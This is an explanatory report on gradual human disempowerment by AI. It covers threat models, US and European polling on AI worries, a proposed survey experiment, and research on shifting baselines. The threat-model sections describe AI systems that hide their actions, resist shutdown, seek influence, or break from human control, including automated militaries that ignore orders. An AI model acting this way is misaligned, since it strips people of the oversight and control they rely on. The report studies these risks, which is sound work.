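# Why a gradual loss of human influence to AI seems less urgent when nobody suffers

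## What the risk is and what urgency means

Companies and governments are handing more and more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers fear that people will lose control over their own future as a result, and describe two broad ways this could happen. In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control from people quickly and against their will. In gradual disempowerment, AI systems replace people bit by bit in the economy, the state and culture, and human influence over all three shrinks without any coordinated seizure of power.

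Unlike a sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment might have no culprit or date, and it might have no victims for a long time, since living standards could rise while it went on. People may find it less urgent for that reason. The evidence in this report should let readers judge how much of the low urgency rests on good reasons for waiting and how much comes from the way people notice and rank dangers. The same evidence also bears on how to describe the risk honestly and how to divide money between preventing it and preventing a sudden takeover.

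### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, defines loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. AI systems could bring this about by undermining human control only if they had the ability to do it, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. The usual worry about the tendency is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims that differ from what its developers or users want. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrong aim might hide what it was doing or resist shutdown.

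Gradual disempowerment does not require AI systems to hide or resist. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described a similar "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that work too fast or too opaquely for anyone to check, or stop checking because they trust the results. But the two ideas are not identical. A worker who fully understood the system that replaced her would still lose the bargaining power that came with the job.

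Researchers have given the passive kind less attention. The 2025 edition noted that most work in the field had focused on "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine human control, and the 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control mentions the passive kind only in a footnote. That is changing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the gradual build-up of economic, cultural and governmental influence by AI systems as one of the routes to loss of control. In October 2026, CBS News brought the idea to a mass audience with *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, a headline that suggests the editors expected few readers to know about it.

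Power concentration is a related but separate danger, in which influence passes to a small group of people rather than away from people altogether. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales gives the example of a group that uses AI to seize power over everyone else. The two dangers might be hard to tell apart at first. In its 2025 profile *Gradual disempowerment*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects some companies and governments to gain a great deal of power from AI before they too begin to lose it.

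### Why institutions might stop serving people

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early description of the slow scenario in *What failure looks like* (2019). He noted that some goals are easier to measure than others. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual safety, for example, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Machine learning improves by trial and error against a measure, so he expected it to push institutions ever harder towards what is easy to measure. Police forces would produce a false sense of security. Investors would own shares in very profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was changing the world.

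For a while people could fix this by choosing better measures. Eventually choosing them would become too complicated for human reasoning, and machines would take over that job as well. Christiano called the result "going out with a whimper" and contrasted it with a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence for themselves break away from human control during some crisis. The whimper is hard to treat as urgent because, as he saw it, people really would get richer for a time, and there might be no single point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

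Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail to make AI systems that try to do what people intend. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even without that kind of failure. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview (2025) that civilisation could drift out of human control even if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, likens the scenario to Christiano's whimper, with perhaps somewhat better-behaved AI.

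Their argument starts from the fact that economies and governments, despite producing wars and pollution, have on the whole served people tolerably well. There are more of us than there used to be, and we are richer and live longer. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also cannot function without human participation, an implicit tie that the authors think matters a great deal. A firm needs staff, and a state that relies on income tax needs people who earn wages. This need gives people leverage, the power to force a change by withholding labour, votes, money or cooperation.

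People can lose influence to AI without anyone wanting that outcome, because competition is enough to cause it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a series of ordinary decisions, each of which sensibly hands a little more control to AI. A financial firm adopts an AI trading system and beats its human rivals. A politician wins an election with AI advisers. Both feel successful rather than less powerful, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price drops because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

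Institutions that run on AI may also pursue their existing aims more ruthlessly. A media company that wants attention already has interests slightly at odds with its audience's. If AI systems let it produce far more addictive material, that conflict grows, even though the company's stated goal has not changed.

The third part of the argument is that the loss of influence would probably spread beyond the economy. If it didn't, voters could use the state to correct it, through taxes or regulation. But economic power shapes political decisions and the stories people hear about the world, and changes in culture alter how people vote and what they buy. Each loss therefore weakens people's means of reversing the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe, the field's term for an event that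 permanently destroys humanity's potential.

This argument rests on mechanisms, without a measured probability. Competition plainly pushes firms to adopt whatever works. It is much less certain that losses in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another faster than people could respond, and permanence is the hardest part to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses this last point and divides the path into three stages: people transfer authority to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, and then the realistic ways of getting it back disappear. Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. A society that delegates nearly everything may still keep the right to decide, some alternatives to the systems it uses, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

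### The version in which nobody suffers

A comfortable loss of influence is gradual disempowerment in which people stay well off and do not suffer, at least for a long time. This is a coherent possibility. 80,000 Hours grant that some versions could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society expertly managed by benevolent AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as an outcome separate from extinction and the collapse of civilisation because it could arrive with everyone alive and prosperous. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, might look after humanity as well as anyone could with the resources it set aside for the purpose, though people would have lost their say over how large that share was.

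The comfort might not last. Kulveit and his co-authors think the process could end in human extinction. Once the most powerful institutions no longer need people, they lose the pressure to keep meeting people's needs, and only goodwill or good design would make them do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive the process for long. Someone could therefore be right that a permanently comfortable, powerless humanity would be acceptable and still underrate the risk.

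A gradual loss of influence could also make a sudden one possible. Christiano imagined armies and bureaucracies automating until, one day, military leaders give an order and the system doesn't carry it out. They might try to respond immediately and find that their response depends on the same automated systems. The distinction between slow and sudden risks is useful, but actual events may not fit it.

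What people lose during the comfortable stage is easier to see with a distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment the human share of influence shrinks while people may go on living well. In absolute disempowerment people can no longer secure their own needs. Here is an invented economy in which human income doubles while the human share of total income falls from 60% to 10%:

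| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income that reaches people | 60 | 120 |
| Income that automated firms keep and spend on more machines | 40 | 1,080 |
| Total income | 100 | 1,200 |
| Human share | 60% | 10% |

Judged by the first row alone, people are much better off, because they can buy twice as much of everything whose price has stayed the same. But some things, such as political lobbying and land, work like an auction or a contest, where a bidder's share of the money matters more than the amount. Suppose a fixed stock of land went to bidders in proportion to what they spent. People would have held 60% of it before and would hold 10% afterwards, despite having twice the income. As long as they have enough land, energy and food, their loss is only relative. It becomes absolute if the bidding extends to things they need to live and they can no longer pay for them. The income figures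 alone don't show how close that point is.

### Four questions behind urgency

People often call a problem urgent when they mean that it is big. Distinguishing the two makes most disagreements about gradual disempowerment clearer. A common test for choosing what to work on, given by Benjamin Todd in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, is to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected. Urgency also involves time. It depends on how large the loss would be, how likely it is, how much working on it would help, and how much harm a year's delay would do.

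Let *L* be the size of the loss and *p* its probability. Suppose a given effort removes a fraction *r* of that probability if it starts now, and a fraction *s* if it starts a year later. Starting now reduces the expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*, and waiting a year makes that reduction smaller by *p* × (*r* − *s*) × *L*.

Two hypothetical risks, A and B, would cause equally large losses. Risk A has a probability of 10%, and a given effort would reduce that probability by a fiftieth whether it began this year or next. Risk B has a probability of 2%, and the same effort would reduce it by a tenth if it began now but by only a twentieth if it began next year. Starting now lowers the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points in either case. Waiting a year leaves that reduction unchanged for risk A but halves it for risk B, so risk B is more urgent even though it is less likely. Waiting can also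 help. If a year of research would show which remedies work, a later start might achieve more than an early one.

The doubts that 80,000 Hours lists about gradual disempowerment fit these questions well. A future without human control might be nearly as good as one with it, which would make the loss small. AI systems that do not scheme against people may be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or there may be no good remedy. Advanced AI may also help people solve the problem later, in which case delay would do little harm.

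A slow process doesn't mean that action can wait. The deadline for action is the moment when people lose the means of changing course, and this could come well before anyone is worse off. Christiano expected that states that slowed down late would fall behind economically and militarily, so slowing down might become harder the longer everyone else had been speeding up. Whether this would happen is an open question.

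All of this concerns warranted urgency, or how soon action is actually needed. Perceived urgency is how soon and how strongly people feel that a problem needs action. Either can exceed the other, so finding that the public is calm about gradual disempowerment would not by itself be evidence that the public is wrong.

The difference between worry and salience complicates perceived urgency. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. A voter can sincerely tell a pollster that AI worries her a great deal, then just as sincerely name rent and hospital waiting times as the country's biggest problems. A politician with room for two or three priorities has more reason to act on the second answer.

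An issue can quickly become more salient after a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that pushes it onto the political agenda. A failed takeover attempt by AI would surely count as one. Christiano doubted that societies would respond to influence-seeking AI without a clear warning shot like this, and he added that if people got good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. He was writing about the sudden catastrophe he called a "bang", but the gradual one he described as a "whimper" may never produce a warning shot.

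## Measuring how urgent people find it

It seems natural that people would worry less about a slow loss of influence than about a sudden takeover, but existing polls can only partly check whether they do. The polls show that people do worry about slow harms from AI. Almost nobody has tested whether they worry about a slow loss of influence in which nobody suffers.

### Slow harms and rogue AI

The largest of these surveys comes from Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Respondents flagged which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

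By that measure, 64% worried about job loss, the top concern in every state. Fewer worried about cognitive dependency (56%), in which people who rely on AI become unable to think for themselves, and misinformation (52%). A rogue AI that destroys civilisation ranked last of the 20 harms, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*.

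Slowness is not enough to keep people calm, since the slower harms rank above the more sudden one in this order. Jobs tend to disappear firm by firm and skills fade over years, while rogue AI is the closest of the reported harms to a sudden takeover.

Polls from 2026 confirm that the concern about work is widespread. In June, 71% of the 3,488 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected the same over the next ten years. But people often expect the job losses to affect somebody else. In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, while only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own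 job obsolete.

General unease about AI has not risen steadily. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. The share was 37% in 2021, but Pew worded the question differently that year. The recent increase has been among adults under 30, whose concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. In Gallup's polling, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level.

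The 27% for rogue AI needs more caution, because other surveys have found much higher numbers for similar fears. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A YouGov survey earlier that year found 41% concerned that technology in general would end the human race. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) puts concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls.

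Opinion may well have shifted between late 2025 and September 2026, but the spread from 27% to 73% is probably due in large part to how the questions were asked. People going through a list of 20 harms can skip the far-fetched ones, whereas people asked a single question about human survival have to answer it, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer. Comparing harms within one poll is therefore safer than comparing one harm across polls. Within polls, the order is fairly stable. YouGov's respondents were about twice as likely to be concerned about misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%) as about the end of humanity, and Quinnipiac's were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans.

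Job loss may worry people more than rogue AI for reasons other than its slowness. It is more familiar, most people probably think it more likely, and they can picture it happening to a neighbour. It also causes suffering, since a person who loses her job may lose her home. Fear of job loss is therefore a poor guide to how people would feel about a loss of influence that left them well off.

Cognitive dependency is a better guide here because it could be painless. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. About a fifth of the 56% who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of the 44% who did not worry. These rough fractions imply that about a quarter of all respondents expected significant disruption, and that more than half of that group were not worried about dependency. People who used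 AI at work every day were also less likely to worry about dependency (46%) than people who never used it at work (62%).

This has at least three possible explanations. Experience may reassure people because the danger is smaller than it looks from outside. People who fear dependency may avoid AI in the first place. Or people may stop noticing dependency as it grows, which would make the public less likely to raise the alarm about a gradual harm. Surveying each person only once can't show which explanation is right. Familiarity does not seem to remove worry about AI in general, though. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and found that 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults.

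### Why the public looks both alarmed and indifferent

Many people who think AI is harmful do not treat it as a priority. In a June 2026 poll of 1,012 likely voters for the news outlet Puck, 43% expected AI to be harmful for humanity on balance and 36% expected it to be helpful. When the same respondents picked the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16, 1% chose AI, according to Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026). Counting second choices as well, 4% chose AI and 46% chose the cost of living.

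Other countries show a similar gap. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. This result deserves some extra credence because it is inconvenient for the foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk.

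In the United States the pattern lasted into the autumn of 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in late October. On the day of the midterm elections, about four in ten voters in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) named the economy as the top issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Only 6% of the senior congressional staffers in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) had expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters, whereas 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

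Much of the gap between worry and priority comes from how pollsters ask the question. Respondents who tick worries on a list of 20 can tick all of them. If they have to rank the list, an item can fall because another rises, even if nobody has become less worried about it. If they can choose only one item, the poll doesn't record what they would have put second. Open-ended questions are harder still, because respondents have to think of the problem unaided. Gallup (2026) asks Americans an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country, and its *Most Important Problem* table puts the advancement of computers and technology at 1%.

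Even among fears about AI, making people choose one can change which fear appears to dominate. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which people named their single greatest concern. Higher electricity bills came first at 29%, followed by blackouts at 24% and job loss at 21%.

| What respondents did | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
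| Rated each of 20 harms from AI (Anthropic) | Job loss | 64% |
| Named one top concern about AI (RealClearPolling) | Job loss | 21% |
| Chose the two biggest of 16 national issues (Puck) | AI | 4% |
| Named the country's most important problem, with no list (Gallup) | Computers and technology | 1% |

The rows come from different samples and do not all concern the same thing, so the 64% and the 1% cannot be compared directly. Two people could easily quote accurate figures from them and reach opposite conclusions about whether the public cares. Anthropic warns against this kind of comparison in its own survey. Respondents could choose only three hopes for AI but any number of fears, so the 48% who hoped for cures for disease and the 64% who feared job loss do not show that fear outweighs hope.

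Small changes in wording can also affect how much concern a survey finds. In March 2026, 52% of respondents in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year. When asked about losing a job within a year *because of AI*, 56% were concerned. Anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job, so the second number should not be higher than the first. Naming a vivid cause seems to have brought out worry that the broader question did not.

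Rankings are a better guide than ratings to what politicians will act on, but a legislator who only wants to know whether voters would accept a law on AI can use the ratings. The rankings treat AI as a single issue, so they cannot show that people neglect gradual disempowerment in favour of sudden takeover. Whatever keeps AI at 1% or 4% lowers the priority of both risks.

The low ranking might not last. By early 2026 AI was 29th of the 39 issues that Blue Rose Research tracked, but it had risen in importance more than any other over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from the firm's polling that AI had become a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, but few voters prioritize those issues. In Puck's poll, gun rights and abortion were each among the top two issues for 2% of voters, and climate change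 and the environment, at 6%, were still ahead of AI.

Americans' opposition to data centres near them grew during 2026, while their pessimism about AI as a whole did not clearly change. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys of a largely unchanged panel, one early in the year and one in the summer. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

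### The question pollsters rarely ask

Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, among them jobs, privacy, children's safety, the creative arts and household utility costs. None was about how much influence people would have over their society. The closest was the effectiveness of government services, but a government could deliver services effectively while ignoring what people wanted.

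Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports for the polling centre AP-NORC that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, and just as many say the same of protecting workers. This is the best available evidence that people care about collective control, but "human control" covers two dangers. One respondent may have been picturing a machine that resists being switched off, and another a parliament that nobody needs to listen to. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that people had little confidence in either main party to manage AI.

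Other surveys cover particular decisions. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI alone decide whom to hire, lend to, admit to college or release on parole, or which patient should have a medical procedure first. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% did not want AI involved at all. In the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 80% of respondents said they would refuse a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor.

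Attitudes like these can change quickly. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and put the same questions to a similar number in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26% across the situations described in the survey.

People may want a human in charge only because they expect AI to make mistakes, in which case they might hand over control once it stopped making them. Quinnipiac found some evidence against this when it asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only a human. The 14% apparently preferred a less accurate human to a more accurate machine. The 81% are harder to interpret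 because they may have assumed that two readers catch more errors than one.

Strongly wanting humans involved in each decision is different from worrying about losing collective influence. A bank could have a human approve every loan while competition left that person no real choice about what to approve. And people object to AI making decisions about *them*, which is more personal than who decides the direction of the economy.

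Fear of cognitive dependency has the same limitation. It concerns people's minds, while gradual disempowerment concerns their leverage, and either can change without the other. A country's people could be sharp, independent thinkers and still have very little power, because no firm needs their labour and no government relies on their taxes. People in another country might ask an AI what to cook, whom to marry and how to vote, yet still be able to remove their government.

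*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants to measure whether individuals end up with false beliefs or otherwise lose their grip on their own situation. It found that assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving users' values, and that the users then seemed to follow them word for word. The study cites the larger argument about society made by Kulveit and his co-authors, but its scope is deliberately narrower. Its findings could be alarming for those individuals and still reveal little about whether human labour or votes carry less weight.

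The fear of losing jobs may include some concern about power, though it is hard to know how much. In the Blue Rose Research polling, 54% wanted the government to respond to job losses from AI by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% by giving people money directly. If people cared only about income, the two options should have been closer. The gap might reflect a wish to remain needed, since being needed gives people leverage. It might equally reflect pride in earning a living or a dislike of handouts, and the responses don't distinguish between these motives.

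Voters care about who holds power in other contexts. The state of democracy ranked near the top of the list on election day, and 29% of Puck's voters put political corruption among their two biggest issues, though most of them were presumably thinking of people rather than AI. AI's low ranking therefore doesn't show that people don't mind losing their say. They may mind a great deal but not connect the loss with AI.

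No published survey appears to have described a future in which people are comfortable but powerless and then asked how urgent it would be to prevent it. Related research includes *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which has a group of questions on the loss of human control, but its experiment tests the effect of describing AI in human terms and does not address whether the people in the scenario are comfortable.

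### An experiment that would answer it

Researchers could fill this gap with a fairly simple survey experiment. Each respondent would read one of four short scenarios, assigned at random. All four would end with people permanently unable to decide how their society develops. Across the four, every combination would appear of a change that takes decades or a few days and people who stay healthy and prosperous or become poor and ill. Respondents would rate from 0 to 100 how urgent it was for governments to act.

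Keeping everything else equal is difficult. If the slow scenario also seemed to leave more time for prevention, respondents would be right to call it less urgent, and their answers would reflect good judgement rather than a blind spot. All four vignettes should give the same probability and the same last date for effective action. They should also specify whether elections continue. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that formal authority could survive after effective influence has gone, but respondents who read that people still vote may assume, unless told otherwise, that voters still make the decisions.

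A fifth group could read about a future in which people are just as comfortable but have kept their influence. If respondents found it about as urgent to prevent this future as the one in which comfortable people lose their influence, they would be reacting to AI in general rather than to that loss.

The number of people needed depends on how large the effect is and how reliably the study should detect it. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. This requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Suppose suffering changes urgency ratings by 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings are spread, is 25 points, the effect is a modest 5 points on the scale.

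To find the overall effect of suffering, or of speed, researchers compare one half of the sample with the other. With a total of *N* people across the four groups, the standard error of this comparison is 2/√*N* standard deviations. Setting 2.8 × 2/√*N* equal to 0.2 gives *N* = 784.

Comfort may lower urgency mainly when the change is also slow, which statisticians call an interaction. To detect it, researchers measure how much comfort lowers urgency in the slow scenarios and in the sudden ones, then subtract one result from the other. This calculation compares quarters of the sample instead of halves, so its standard error doubles to 4/√*N*. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations therefore takes four times as many people, or 3,136, which is about the size of Pew's June survey. An interaction half as large would require more than 12,500 people, so a small study that found no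 interaction would be only weak evidence that none exists.

Here are four results the experiment might produce, using invented average ratings:

| What lowers urgency | Sudden, suffering | Sudden, comfortable | Slow, suffering | Slow, comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 70 | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| Slowness | 70 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Only the two together | 70 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| Neither | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

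The first result would mean that people discount any loss of influence that leaves them well off, even a sudden one. The second would mean that the pace of change matters even when people get hurt. The third would mean that people take slow harm and painless takeovers seriously, and discount only a loss of influence that is both gradual and painless. The fourth would suggest that people object to losing influence however it happens. Something else would then have to explain why people give AI low priority, perhaps that few have heard of gradual disempowerment or that they think it unlikely.

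Ratings of urgency alone would not show whether people were making a mistake, so a survey should also ask how bad they think the final outcome would be. Someone who thinks a comfortable life without influence is a good life has a reason to find its loss less urgent, and disagreeing with her means arguing about values. Someone who thinks the slow and sudden outcomes are equally bad, likely and preventable, but still wants to deal with the sudden one first, does not have that reason and might change her mind when she sees her answers side by side. The survey should also ask whether respondents believed that the comfort would last. Many might not, and their high ratings would then reflect a fear of the suffering that the vignette was meant to exclude.

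## How slow change escapes notice

The well-known story that a frog will leap out of hot water but stay in slowly heated water until it boils is false. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) calls the story apocryphal, but uses it to name the possibility that people will get used to a gradual, harmful change that they would have chosen to prevent had they known where it would end.

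Gradual disempowerment could seem less urgent than a sudden takeover simply because it is slow, whether or not anyone suffers. No published experiment appears to have tested this for the loss of human influence to AI. The available evidence concerns weather, coloured dots, jars of pennies and voters, so applying each finding to AI requires some argument.

People might miss a gradual loss of control, as in an imaginary office where an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a month. At first the staff can overturn any of them, but each year the number they can overturn falls by 5%, perhaps because the decisions come faster or because fewer people understand them.

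| Year | Decisions staff could overturn | Fall since the year before | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 950 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 774 | 5% | 23% |
| 10 | 599 | 5% | 40% |
| 15 | 463 | 5% | 54% |

If a manager's staff lose 5% of their remaining power to correct a system each year, she sees only a small fall when she compares each year with the last. Comparing year 15 with the start would show her that they have lost more than half of that power, since 0.95 to the power 15 is about 0.46. The loss may not matter much if all the lost decisions were about minor matters such as stationery, but she is unlikely to ask which decisions they were if she hasn't noticed the fall.

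### A moving sense of normal

Moore and her co-authors worked out what people compare the weather with when they judge it. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. People tweet about the weather more when it is unusual, so the number of weather tweets is a rough measure of how remarkable they find a temperature. Because some places had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, the researchers could see how repeated exposure changed the response.

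People got used to new temperatures quickly. Unusual cold stopped attracting extra comment after more than five consecutive years of it. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to become unremarkable even faster, though that estimate was less precise. People apparently based their idea of normal weather on the weather two to eight years earlier, and the most recent of those years counted most.

People had stopped commenting on extreme temperatures that still affected them. To check whether people had adapted, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure.

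Suppose the staff in the imaginary office have similar memories and always compare the present with three years earlier. From year 3 onwards, the fall they saw would stay at 14%. An employee who joined in year 10 and clearly remembered her first month would see a fall of 23% by year 15, when the true fall since the start was 54%. Random variation would make the trend even harder to see. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of people's memories to high-emissions climate projections, about a quarter of the years up to 2100 were cooler than people would expect.

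One reason for caution in applying this to AI is that the study measured what people remark on, which is different from what they care about. Someone can stop tweeting about the heat and still vote for a carbon tax. The researchers say the link between remarkable weather and support for climate policy is not straightforward, although they found some signs that recent temperatures affect whether people believe in climate change.

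A moving baseline hides only changes that are slow compared with people's memories. Someone in late 2026 who judged AI by what she had known two to eight years earlier would be comparing it with the AI of 2018 to 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so she could hardly miss the difference. But people's influence may shrink much more slowly than AI improves, and it is harder to observe. Moving baselines therefore more plausibly explain why people would overlook a loss of influence that takes decades than one that takes five years.

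### When the meaning of a problem shifts

People can also misjudge a change they are watching closely, because they gradually alter what they count as an example. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier classed as not blue.

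The effect persisted even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, or when they offered $10 prizes for the most consistent answers. It also appeared in more complicated judgements. When clearly unethical research proposals became rare, participants acting as an ethics board started to reject ambiguous ones that they would previously have allowed.

In gradual disempowerment, cases of lost control would become more common, which could make people less likely to recognize borderline cases. Levari and colleagues found a similar effect with colors in one experiment with 22 students. When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, the students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. By analogy, people might be shocked by the first company that lets AI reject job applicants without any human check, but see this as ordinary administration once most companies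 do it.

The better-tested effect might apply too. As decisions that people make themselves become rare, the idea of a "human decision" could widen until it includes a manager who clicks "approve" without reading anything. People surveyed might then keep saying that humans make the important decisions long after that had stopped being true. This is speculation from experiments on dots, faces and research proposals, but researchers could test it cheaply by showing people a series of workplace decisions with varying amounts of human involvement and changing how often each kind appeared.

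Even if shifting categories affect how people see AI, they would not explain why slow changes seem less urgent than sudden ones. In another of the experiments, blue dots became rarer gradually for some students and abruptly for others, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly. With only 37 students, the researchers could have missed a small difference, but the result suggests that people's categories shift because examples become rarer or more common, however quickly this happens.

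The direction of the effect also depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that research on visual search usually finds the reverse, with people more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. For example, a baggage screener who almost never sees a knife may overlook one. If noticing a loss of human control is more like searching luggage than naming colours, people could get better at it as cases become more common.

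### Wrongdoing and democracy in small steps

Nobody should rely on the experiment that seems to fit gradual disempowerment best. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to check estimates of the money in photographed jars of pennies. Participants earned money for approving an estimate, but they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%, and they risked a $5 penalty if it was not.

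Each jar held about $10. Half the participants saw estimates that rose by roughly 40 cents a round until they reached $14. The others saw estimates that stayed accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. Participants reportedly approved 52% of these after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump.

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. He explained why in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe the origins of the data in their joint work. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He also said he had never had access to the raw data. Gino, who has denied fraud, lost her tenure at Harvard that year after allegations of research misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard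 revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The failed replication is reason enough to give the 52% and 24% figures almost no weight.

Research on people's own misconduct gives mixed results. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments from which David Welsh and his colleagues concluded that people find it easier to justify bad behaviour when it develops gradually. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they got the chance straight away than when they had already engaged in minor forms. Together, the findings suggest that small steps don't always make large ones easier. Justifying one's own behaviour differs from noticing somebody else's, however, so these results are weak evidence about whether the public would notice a gradual loss of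 influence.

Experiments on the erosion of democracy are a closer match to the AI case, because they concern influence over an institution. Most show respondents a hypothetical candidate who breaks a democratic norm once, whereas real elected leaders tend to weaken democracy over several years. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) instead had American respondents react to an incumbent as a series of transgressions unfolded. Respondents held incumbents to account sooner when the transgressions started severe and grew milder than when they started mild and grew more severe.

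Voters could be slower to oppose a gradual erosion of democracy than a sudden one even if they overlook nothing. Suppose a voter decides to remove any leader who commits a transgression rated 6 or higher on a ten-point scale of severity. One leader's transgressions are rated 2, 4, 6 and 8, in that order, and another's 8, 6, 4 and 2. The voter turns against the second leader immediately and the first only at the third step, even though she has judged every step correctly. To find out whether gradual change does make voters overlook transgressions, researchers would have to check whether people react less strongly to the same severe transgression when milder ones have led up to it.

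Yeung also found that respondents were slower to punish incumbents whose transgressions varied sporadically than those whose transgressions became milder. Transgressions that vary sporadically can therefore delay a response, as steadily worsening ones do.

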